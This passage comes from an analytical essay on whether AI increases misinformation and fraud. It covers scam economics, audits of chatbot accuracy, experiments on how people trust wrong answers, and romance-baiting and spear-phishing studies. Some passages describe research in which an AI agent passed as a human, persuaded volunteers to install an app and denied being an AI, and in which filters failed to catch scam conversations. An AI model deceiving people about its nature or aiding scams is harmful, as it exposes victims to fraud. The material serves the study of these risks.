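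A database like this contains only the cases that somebody noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it may have gaps. The gaps are likely to be largest for text, because a persona that passes for an ordinary member of a discussion group doesn't attract fact-checkers the way a deepfake of a president does.

Two of the 2023 sceptics, Simon and Altay, restated their position in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), where they argue that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered far more in 2024 than anything AI produced. Campaigns and their allies spent over $15 billion on that year's American elections, although many studies find that political advertising barely changes votes. If professionals with that much money struggle to persuade people, cheaper text should not make much difference. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) is also sceptical but gives a different account of what limits AI's effect.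 It reports that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, because hiding it carries legal and reputational risks, and that social context strongly affects whether content catches on.

Most of this evidence is about broadcasting a message to many people, and most of it concerns political content in wealthy democracies, a limit that Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge in their own argument. They called the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them "entirely speculative" and set it aside, though by 2025 Simon and Altay counted human-AI relationships among the main claims they had to answer. Kapoor and Narayanan found four financial scams in their 78 cases and excluded scams from their argument, because scams have "very different dynamics" and a more sophisticated fake could be more convincing.

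That exclusion removes much of the apparent conflict between the two views. A false post competes for attention with everything else online, so making more of them soon stops helping. A scammer answering a reply already has the target's attention but lacks time. Schneier's work fits this division. He highlights how AI speeds up scams, but *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* reports that he and Nathan Sanders, in an analysis of the 2024 elections, argue that the feared "death of truth" did not arrive. Swarms are hard to fit into this division because they would bring one-to-one conversation into politics.

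### What a reply is worth to a scammer

Suppose that a stranger answers a scammer's first message. Pursuing the reply costs c in labour, and with probability p the stranger ends up paying a sum v. The scammer's expected profit is pv − c, so the reply is worth pursuing only if

p > c/v

In an invented example, a scam brings in $2,000 if the target pays, and a worker's time costs $40 per reply. The chance of payment then has to be above 2% for the scam to make a profit. If AI cuts the labour cost to $2, the break-even chance falls to 0.1%, so the scammer can profitably pursue people who are twenty times less likely to pay. Smaller sums also become worth pursuing. With a 1% chance of payment, the scam has to bring in more than $200, rather than more than $4,000.

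*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses a model of this kind to explain why scammers tell a story so notorious that it seems a poor way to lure the unwary. In one collection of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised fortune and another 34% named some other West African country. Herley argues that the absurd story saves the scammer work. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but each reply starts a long and laborious correspondence, and the scammer wastes the most effort on people who play along for a while and then back out. The story puts these people off at the start, so most of the remaining replies come from the most gullible.

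In Herley's notation, d is the share of people who would pay, G is the net gain from each of them and C is the cost of an attempt that fails. Attacking everyone makes a profit only if

d > C/(G + C)

This is the same condition as before, with C equal to c and G equal to v − c. If 1% of people would pay, a success has to net 99 times what a failure costs. When that condition fails, the scammer needs to pick targets, and can use the wording of the email to do it.

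When conversations take little effort, scammers have much less reason to use this filter. For example, a scammer might choose between sending a million copies of a far-fetched email and a million copies of a plausible one. The figures are again invented, and each payment is $2,000.

| | Far-fetched email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 200 | 10,000 |
| People who pay | 10 | 50 |
| Share of replies that lead to payment | 5% | 0.5% |
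| Profit if each reply costs $40 | $12,000 | −$300,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $2 | $19,600 | $80,000 |

When each reply costs the scammer $40, the plausible email loses a lot of money, even though it finds five times as many victims. At $2 a reply, it is much more profitable than the absurd story. The scammer therefore switches to it, and people who used to delete the message now receive one they might answer. Advice to watch for ridiculous stories and clumsy English becomes much less useful. The share of conversations that end in payment also falls from 5% to 0.5%, even as the number of victims rises, so a low success rate would not show that AI had made no difference.

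Cheap attempts also make fraud less risky to start. In one of Herley's examples, each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds. A scammer with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At $1 each, the same budget buys 10,000 attempts, and the chance of finding nobody falls below 0.01%. The scammer can then learn from those attempts which targets are promising, which Herley thought would be hard for a beginner because victims were so rare.

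Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails make money. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails because they don't know any better, and a smaller number of well-made emails bring in most of the profit. If so, fewer scammers were using a deliberate filter than Herley supposed, and AI would mainly help beginners write like professionals. The break-even condition would hold either way.

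### Costs that do not fall

The sceptics' best reply on fraud is that c is only one of the scammer's costs. And v is the part of the victim's money that the scammer keeps. Herley notes that thieves can steal bank passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage "mules", people who pass the money on. If banks stopped nine payments in ten, the scammer would keep an average of $200 from each willing victim instead of $2,000. The break-even chance at $2 a reply would then rise from 0.1% to 1%, half of what it was before AI.

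Delivery is another limit. A spam filter that blocks half the messages halves the number of replies, though it does not change whether a given reply is worth pursuing. Deleting fake accounts has a similar effect, since the operator has to replace a persona that took months to establish. The labour may now be cheap, but establishing a new persona still takes months.

Scammers also compete with one another. If every gang can hold thousands of conversations, the same people will receive many more approaches, and some will stop answering strangers. If this cut the payment rate for the plausible email from 0.5% to 0.05%, the scammer would take $10,000 from five victims, spend $20,000 on replies and lose money even with AI. In one example from Herley's model, a tenfold fall in the share of people who would pay cuts the number of victims about 24-fold, because the scammer also has to be choosier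 about whom to approach.

These costs limit how much AI can help a scammer, but most of them already existed when replies were expensive. They would have to grow to cancel out a twentyfold fall in labour cost. How much AI matters therefore depends on labour's share of the total cost, which probably varies by scam. AI could save a lot in romance-baiting, which takes weeks of conversation with each victim, but much less in a fake invoice scam that needs one email and a bank account.

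Kapoor and Narayanan think AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt it. But their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) says an attacker can do harm without going through that process. Their hope depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers from a given capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call for defences at the points an attack has to pass through, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or phishing. This position is weaker than the claim that AI changes nothing, because it requires somebody to build those defences. Kapoor and Narayanan also think governments have so far done too little to build them.

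For propaganda, the limit on attention looks firmer. A swarm can write as many posts as its operators want, but people will read only so many, and they already have friends and favourite commentators. Its best chance is to join conversations that people already follow. Platforms have mixed incentives to prevent this. Schroeder and colleagues note that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, although a platform would also lose money if real users left.

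### What would favour each view

Several observations would help to decide between the two views.

| What to observe | Labour was the main limit if | Other limits matter more if |
|---|---|---|
| Opening messages | Absurd stories give way to plausible ones | Absurd stories stay common and profitable |
| Choice of targets | Scammers hold long, tailored conversations with people who have little money or speak less common languages | Scammers keep to the same groups as before |
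| Number of victims | It rises even where banks and platforms have not changed their controls | It follows changes in those controls, however cheap text becomes |
| Staff | Operations take more money with fewer people writing messages | Operations still need as many people for each dollar taken |
| Political personas | They gain lasting followings among real users and shift opinions | They multiply while their real audience stays about the same size |

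*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* calls on researchers to make similar measurements of propaganda by recording how long personas persist and how they coordinate, adapt, divide up tasks and interact with people. These measurements would be more informative than the share of scam messages or political posts that AI wrote. A scammer who used a chatbot only to correct his grammar would raise that share without reaching more victims.

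## How often people accept false answers

How many people a chatbot misleads depends on how often its answers are wrong and how often people believe the wrong ones. Auditors measure error rates by grading chatbots' answers to a set of questions. Psychologists measure belief in experiments, mostly by showing people wrong answers from a chatbot and recording what they do. The audits from 2026 show that errors are still common on some subjects and rare on others. In the experiments, people accept most wrong answers on subjects they know little about, but the researchers' choice of questions makes it hard to say how far this applies to daily life.

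### How often answers are wrong now

Auditors get very different results partly because they count different things. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists at public broadcasters in 18 countries grade answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that 81% of the 2,709 answers had some issue and 45% had a significant one. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts. Poor sourcing accounted for much of the rest, and was the main reason Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers. An answer can credit the wrong newspaper and still be true, so the 20% figure is the closest of these to the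 share that would leave a reader with a false belief. Results had improved somewhat since a BBC study in February 2025, which, DW reports, found significant issues in more than half of the answers.

In a larger audit from May 2026, Forum AI collected 12,542 graded answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and announced that 90% of those about American elections were flawed. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* explains that a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet was enough to count as a flaw. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives the share with at least one factual error as nearly 36%, and The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) gives nearly 52% for Grok, the worst of the four. An answer about an election may make a dozen claims, and it counts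 toward the 36% even if its only error is a wrong date, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of what the chatbots wrote was false.

Short questions with a single right answer produce fewer errors. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots that could search the web on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, drawn from same-day BBC News stories over two weeks in February. Four of the six got more than 90% right. When the researchers removed the answer options from a later day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17% on average. This is closer to ordinary use, because people asking about the news don't usually supply five possible answers. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi. Over 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong page or no useful page. When it found the right one, it nearly always read it correctly.

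A small error in the question lowers accuracy far more. Suzgun and colleagues altered details in some questions, much as a user might by misremembering a story. Chatbots that had scored 88 to 96% on the unaltered questions scored 19 to 70% on the altered ones, and the worst of them answered as if the invented detail were true 64% of the time.

Chatbots handle well-known propaganda much better. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 propaganda-based questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked such falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Chatbots probably do better here than on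 the altered BBC questions because journalists have already published corrections of famous falsehoods, but not of one user's faulty memory.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a similar mixture. The British fact-checking charity asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of them. None repeated the central falsehoods behind the sensitive political questions. But some presented outdated policies as current, or gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Mistakes like these are hard to notice because the answer was once true or is true elsewhere.

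Many people now read AI answers without choosing to consult a chatbot, because Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. The start-up Oumi tested these summaries for the *New York Times* on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to The Decoder, accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, but the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked pages also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google objects that SimpleQA doesn't resemble real searches and contains mistakes. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, since it builds software for detecting unsupported claims.

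The most widely reported health audit of 2026 used chatbot answers collected in February 2025. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that two experts judged 49.6% of answers from five chatbots to be problematic, and 19.6% highly so. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* notes that the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. In a small audit of newer versions, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. None of the eight met the reviewers' criterion for potentially harmful advice, and none came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. The two audits asked about different things, so comparing their results doesn't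 show whether chatbots have improved.

### Right once and right every time

An accuracy score usually describes one attempt at each question, but someone who relies on a chatbot every day needs to know how consistently it is right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model has to answer each variant correctly four times out of four, which makes 16 correct answers in all. The five best of the 18 models got 96 to 98% of answers right on a single try but passed only 86% of the groups on average.

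The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% right on a single try. If its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4% of the groups, so its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model failed on all six recorded attempts. Asking again is a weak check because the second answer may repeat the first mistake. A model that answers similar questions correctly may also still get a particular one wrong. When one of the 12 best models made an error in a group, it usually failed on just one variant and got the other three right on every attempt.

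These figures don't transfer directly to questions about health or news, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, the models couldn't search the web, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. The test does show that wrong answers may come with little warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of failed questions, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in correct answers, so these percentages don't show whether a hedge is a sign of error.

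The better systems get roughly one short factual question in ten wrong, and they do worse when the question contains a mistake or calls for a long answer on a disputed subject. None of the auditors used a representative sample of the questions people ask, so the error rate in everyday use could be higher or lower.

### What people do with a wrong answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether having a chatbot available makes people less likely to admit they don't know an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, the researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so that the model they used, Step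 3.5 Flash, would get nearly all of them wrong.

In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without the chatbot and 6% of the time with it. In a repeat that used ready-made wrong answers, the chatbot reduced that rate from 44% to 3%. A third experiment also asked participants how confident they were. With the chatbot, their average confidence rose from about 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. More than half of the responses in that experiment were wrong even without the chatbot, but about nine in ten were wrong with it.

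Financial stakes helped a little. In the fourth experiment, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. They consulted the chatbot on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without stakes, and got 16% right instead of 11%. They also said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people with the same stakes and no chatbot said it 41% of the time. In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as a search summary does, and the share of people without stakes who declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

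In three experiments with 1,372 people, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave secretly controlled whether a chatbot's advice was right or wrong. When participants consulted it and the advice was wrong, they followed it about four times in five. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted an erring chatbot became less accurate but more confident, and neither time pressure nor incentives removed the pattern. The four-in-five figure covers only occasions when people chose to ask, which are probably the ones where they felt least sure or trusted the chatbot most. It would therefore overstate how often a wrong answer persuades someone who merely comes across it.

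Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how people respond to an adviser over several conversations. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share who switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

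| Experiment | The fifth question was one that participants | Told the correct answers | Model had been right every time | Right half the time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | were sure about, and had right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | were sure about, and had right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
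| 4 | were sure about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

Participants relied much less on a model that had misled them if they saw the correct answers, but its record made no difference if they didn't. Those in the fourth row started with a correct answer and an average confidence of 95%, and a model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48% of them to abandon it. The difference between that figure and the 38% beside it could be due to chance.

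The high figures in the first two rows are less surprising because participants began with little more than 20% confidence in their answers. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants in the first experiment would have switched by chance, compared with under 3% in the third, so the model caused nearly all of the switching in the third experiment.

In the fourth experiment, some people had another participant as their adviser instead of GPT-5. People ended up choosing GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65%, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. The human advisers were strangers who had just struggled with the same questions, so this doesn't show that people trust a chatbot more than an expert.

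### Why wrong answers get through

One possible explanation is that chatbots persuade people by giving reasons. Jones and colleagues tested this by replacing the conversation with a bare statement that a certain answer was correct. In the third experiment, the bare statement changed 17% of minds and the conversation changed 42%. Length alone may also be enough to impress people. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

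Good arguments aren't always necessary, though. Marcoccia's participants mostly had no opinion about the films, and a plausible answer was enough. Reasons probably matter most when the chatbot contradicts something a person already believes.

Confident wording also affects how much people trust an answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers evidently respond to expressions of doubt, so part of the problem is that chatbots rarely express it.

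A chatbot's friendliness also affects how often people accept its false answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot with either a friendly or a neutral manner. Each person saw three correct answers and three wrong ones and was free to look things up. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the chatbot wrongly answered the Anopheles mosquito; the correct answer was a tigress. People agreed with the friendly chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's, but the chatbot's manner did not affect whether they checked. A browser extension that recorded the pages they visited showed that some people checked regardless of what the chatbot wrote, while others never did. They differed mainly in the attitudes they brought with them, such as how far they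 already trusted chatbots.

Participants who checked answers with another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who used an ordinary web search did not. This doesn't prove that searching is useless, because those who searched may have been less informed or faced harder questions. However, Yazan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

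The evidence on flattery is weaker. Of the tactics Jones and colleagues identified in their transcripts, flattering the participant was most strongly associated with success. But the study did not randomly assign advisers to flatter. An adviser may have praised people who were already being persuaded, in which case the flattery would be a result of success.

Prior trust probably explains why acceptance starts so high. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues followed the adviser readily from the first conversation, although the researchers had expected them to be wary until it proved itself. In effect, people trusted the adviser until they had evidence against it, and a good record mostly preserved that trust. People follow wrong advice from automated systems because they miss the signs of error or think the system's judgment is better than their own, according to the International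 AI Safety Report of February 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

Of these factors, missing feedback has the clearest experimental support, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned who received feedback in their third experiment, and only the participants who received it learned. It is also the factor most likely to matter outside the laboratory. People mostly ask about things they don't know. If they follow bad career advice, the result may take years to appear and have many other possible causes, and some questions about history or politics never get a decisive answer.

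### Too little trust

Users can also reject correct answers, which researchers call underreliance. Some of Yazan's participants checked every answer because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for a chatbot. In Jones's third experiment, some participants received only the bare statements and never learned the correct answers. When a statement contradicted their own answer, they accepted it only 25% of the time if it was correct and 32% of the time if it was wrong.

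People can also fail to get good advice from a model that is able to give it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Given the full descriptions, the language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. An error audit would have missed this failure because it grades answers to well-written questions, not what users manage to ask and take away.

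The balance between the two kinds of mistake depends on how often the chatbot is right. When participants in Jones's third experiment got no feedback, they accepted 81% of the correct answers that contradicted their own and 48% of the wrong ones. They could therefore tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent, at least on questions where they had a firm opinion. The table applies those two rates to 100 answers from chatbots with different error rates. Oumi measured the 9% error rate for Google's summaries, and the 36% is the share of election answers with a factual error.

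| Error rate | Right and accepted | Right but rejected | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| 9% | 74 | 17 | 4 | 5 |
| 36% | 52 | 12 | 17 | 19 |

With the most accurate chatbot, this reader rejects 19 right answers to avoid a single wrong one and would do better to believe everything, but the same level of suspicion is worthwhile with the least accurate chatbot. The comparison treats every mistake as equally harmful, which is wrong for something like a drug dose, where one false answer may do more harm than 19 right answers would do good. It also assumes that people already have an opinion. The film experiments suggest that people without one would accept nearly everything.

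### From the laboratory to daily life

The experiments show what people do when a chatbot is wrong, but they can't show how often that happens, because the researchers chose questions that would produce bad advice or instructed the model to give it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge this and tried three newer models on their film questions. All three answered the hardest one incorrectly, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they often got the others right. Someone using one of those models would have gained from following its advice on most of the questions.

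People are also sensible to follow advice from someone who knows more than they do. Jones's participants got about half of the two-option questions right, which is no better than chance. Someone who knows that little should usually accept the answers of a chatbot that is right nine times in ten. They cannot know that a psychologist has instructed it to give false answers during the experiment. The figures for acceptance of wrong answers therefore reflect both gullibility and a reasonable habit that the experimenters exploited.

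People normally start to doubt an adviser who contradicts things they know well, but the design of the experiments also removed this clue. Jones and colleagues deliberately picked subjects on which each participant was confident and wrong about as often as confident and right, so a disagreement was little evidence of whether the adviser was reliable. Outside the laboratory, most of what people are sure of is true, so they have reason to doubt a chatbot that gets their own street or profession wrong. This clue may help them less than it seems, because a chatbot that is poor on local streets can still be excellent on tax law.

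The participants had little at stake. Jones's first three experiments used psychology students, and Marcoccia's largest incentive was ten cents a question. Even that small incentive made people consult the chatbot less, so a decision about surgery might make them much more careful. But the people who most need an answer are often tired or frightened, and may have no one else to ask.

Chatbots that behave as usual can improve people's knowledge overall. Britain's AI Security Institute had people look into four political issues with either a chatbot or an internet search. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount in both groups. This held even when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive. The study is good evidence that chatbots don't generally leave people misinformed, but it is weaker evidence about the worst cases, because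 a few people can come away with a serious mistake even when average knowledge improves.

Surveys don't establish how often people accept false answers either. In a 2025 survey that Suzgun and colleagues cite, about half of American adults who get news from chatbots said they had come across information they thought was inaccurate, and about a third said it was hard to tell what is true. Like the ChatGPT survey by Zhan and colleagues, this one misses errors that respondents didn't suspect, and it probably includes some true statements that they disbelieved.

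How much people say they trust AI is also a poor guide to how they act. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) cites surveys in which most people say they don't trust AI to provide medical care or legal advice. Yet Which?, a British consumer group, describes trust in the output of AI tools as "remarkably high", although the best of the six it tested scored 71% on consumer questions. Jones and colleagues found the same mismatch within individuals. Participants who received no feedback rated the consistently wrong model as wrong more often than the consistently right one, but they went on following it just as much.

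### A field study that would settle it

A better study would use questions people really ask. Researchers would recruit a random sample of chatbot users who agree to share their conversations, and experts would grade the answers without knowing who had asked. A day or two later, before any correction, the researchers would ask each user what they now believed about the subject, how sure they were and what they had done about it. They would need to ask about right answers as well as wrong ones, because otherwise they couldn't distinguish a user who spots errors from one who doubts everything.

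The study would have to be large. If 5% of answers are wrong, the researchers would need to grade about 8,000 answers to find 400 errors, which would be enough to estimate the acceptance rate to within about five percentage points. They would need several times as many to compare medical questions with legal ones, or new users with experienced ones.

It would be unethical for researchers to deliberately give people false medical or legal advice, but they could study people who happen to get it from chatbots. Chatbots pick words partly at random, so two people who ask the same question can receive different answers, one right and one wrong. Kelly and colleagues found many questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. For these questions, chance decides who gets the wrong answer, as in a randomized experiment, so researchers could compare what the two groups believe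 and do afterwards. This method wouldn't work for questions that a model gets wrong every time. For those, researchers would need to compare chatbot users with people who looked for the answer without a chatbot, some of whom would also have found a wrong one.

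## Whether AI makes scams succeed more often

A scam succeeds when the victim pays. Before that, the victim usually has to open a message, trust the sender and do what the scammer asks. Researchers can test these steps on volunteers, but they can't let volunteers lose real savings, so almost all the experiments stop before anyone pays. The experiments show that AI can write messages, for a few cents each, that work much better than ordinary spam and sometimes as well as those written by a skilled person, but they don't measure how many more people pay as a result.

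### What romance-baiting gangs use

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of AI use inside working scam operations. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims of romance-baiting and 145 insiders, mainly from compounds in Southeast Asia where crime syndicates hold workers by debt and threats of violence. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

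The insiders said that workers contact large numbers of strangers, find out who has money and who seems lonely, and drop the rest. Once a remaining target trusts the invented friend or partner, the worker hands the conversation to senior staff, who handle the fake investment.

In one division of a scam gang in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff contacted targets and built their trust, nearly always by text and from scripts. Gressel and colleagues conclude that a language model could readily take over this work. However, other gangs may divide the work differently, and the 87% figure doesn't measure how well a model would do the job.

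The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to polish the tone of their drafts, to translate, and to write replies based on the chat so far. At least three-quarters also described synthetic media, such as face-swapping during a short video call meant to reassure a doubtful victim. Fewer than 35% described attempts at automation, such as using a model to answer several victims at once.

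In routine uses, a person still runs the conversation and copies text between the chatbot and the victim. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes similar findings by Reuters journalists, who documented people abducted into scam compounds and forced to use language models on their targets.

None of the insiders reported a scam that ran without people, or even a fully automated trust-building stage. They said this was mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model. Gangs also kept the final stage for their most skilled staff, since a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

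This fits poorly with the view that labour held scammers back. The break-even calculation for pursuing a reply was based on a worker whose time was expensive, but a syndicate that holds people captive pays little for an extra hour of their time. AI therefore saves such a gang less money than it would save a lone swindler. It also lets captive workers write fluently to victims in languages they don't know, such as Arabic, Portuguese or Italian, which the gang could not have forced them to do before.

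The cost comparison may not hold for long. Gressel and colleagues expect scams to become fully automated as models get cheaper and police raid more compounds, because automated scams don't need a compound of captive workers. This is a forecast, and their interviews end in 2025.

The researchers found the 34 interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so they aren't a random sample of scammers. Workers can reliably report which tools they used every day, but they are poorly placed to know whether victims paid more as a result. One syndicate's AI specialist said models saved time and made scripts more convincing, but someone in that job would be likely to think so. The interviews did not provide figures for a gang's takings before and after it adopted AI.

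### A week of texting with a machine

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust by itself. The researchers told volunteers they would text with two people for seven days for a study of online relationships, but one of the two was an AI agent that ran on two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both the human and the AI partner had an invented life story and followed a daily agenda based on scammers' playbooks, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

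Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) installed the AI partner's app and about four (18%) installed the human partner's. They also rated the AI partner higher on a combined measure of trust. A difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two were equally trusted. Volunteers sent the AI 70 to 80% of their messages. One described its company as "almost addictive".

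A difference of six people is weak evidence. Under an exact test for paired answers, it would reach the usual 5% threshold only if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. Ten of the 32 volunteers who started the main study dropped out. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to lack of time or interest, but people who lose interest in texting a stranger would also have escaped a real scam.

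The human partners were also a weak stand-in for real scammers. They came from the lead researcher's university and had six hours of training, whereas people in the compounds do this work all day for months under threat of punishment. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably have done better.

The two requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that its character had mentioned two days earlier in a story about helping a friend. Some volunteers may have had more use for the productivity app, or found the AI's request less abrupt.

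Other features of the trial make both percentages a poor guide to real scams. The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so a request to install something was less alarming than it would be from a stranger met online. Volunteers also had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas real targets can stop replying at any time, and many do so early.

The trial is better evidence that a model can pass as a person for a week. Some volunteers had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know too much, but nearly all of them accepted the model's explanations. When it forgot a volunteer's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted that. After the researchers told the volunteers that one of their partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one, which Gressel and colleagues attribute to hindsight.

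Asking the model whether it was an AI would not have helped. In a separate test, three commercial models playing the same sort of character denied it every time. The researchers also ran three content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none of the filters correctly flagged any of them. Most messages in such a scam are friendly and contain nothing a filter would flag.

### Clicks on phishing emails

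Phishing is much easier to test than romance-baiting, because researchers can send people a harmless email and count how many click the link. Trials of spear phishing, in which the sender writes each message for a specific target, come closest to a fair comparison between AI and human scammers.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mostly through universities, to four groups. The participants expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The first group received a lightly adapted spam email, and the second received an email written by human experts. The third received emails from an AI tool that looked each person up online and wrote to them individually. The fourth received emails from the same tool after a person had checked and sometimes corrected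 them.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial on the 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of its regular security training. The table shows the share of people in each trial who clicked.

| Email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by people | 12% | 4.1% |
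| Generic, by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Targeted, by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Targeted, by AI with human checks | 56% | not tested |

In both trials, targeted emails written by AI worked better than generic ones, but their results differ on how AI compares with a person, partly because the human writers had different tasks. Heiding's experts wrote one email about research positions and sent it to everyone in their group, while the AI tailored each email. In the German trial, a security researcher spent five minutes looking up each target and two minutes writing to them. This was a fairer test of a skilled person against AI, and the person did clearly better.

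The studies also used different models. Heiding's tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of its time. Czybik and colleagues ran small models on their own hardware, partly to protect the employees' data and partly to imitate an attacker who wants to leave no trace with an AI company. They found that ChatGPT produced better profiles of a few consenting volunteers. Today's models are far stronger than those used in either study, so 10% is probably too low an estimate for an attacker now.

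Heiding's groups had only about 25 people each, so the tie at 54% is also compatible with a gap of more than 20 percentage points either way. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same results from the same 101 people, so it isn't a second trial.

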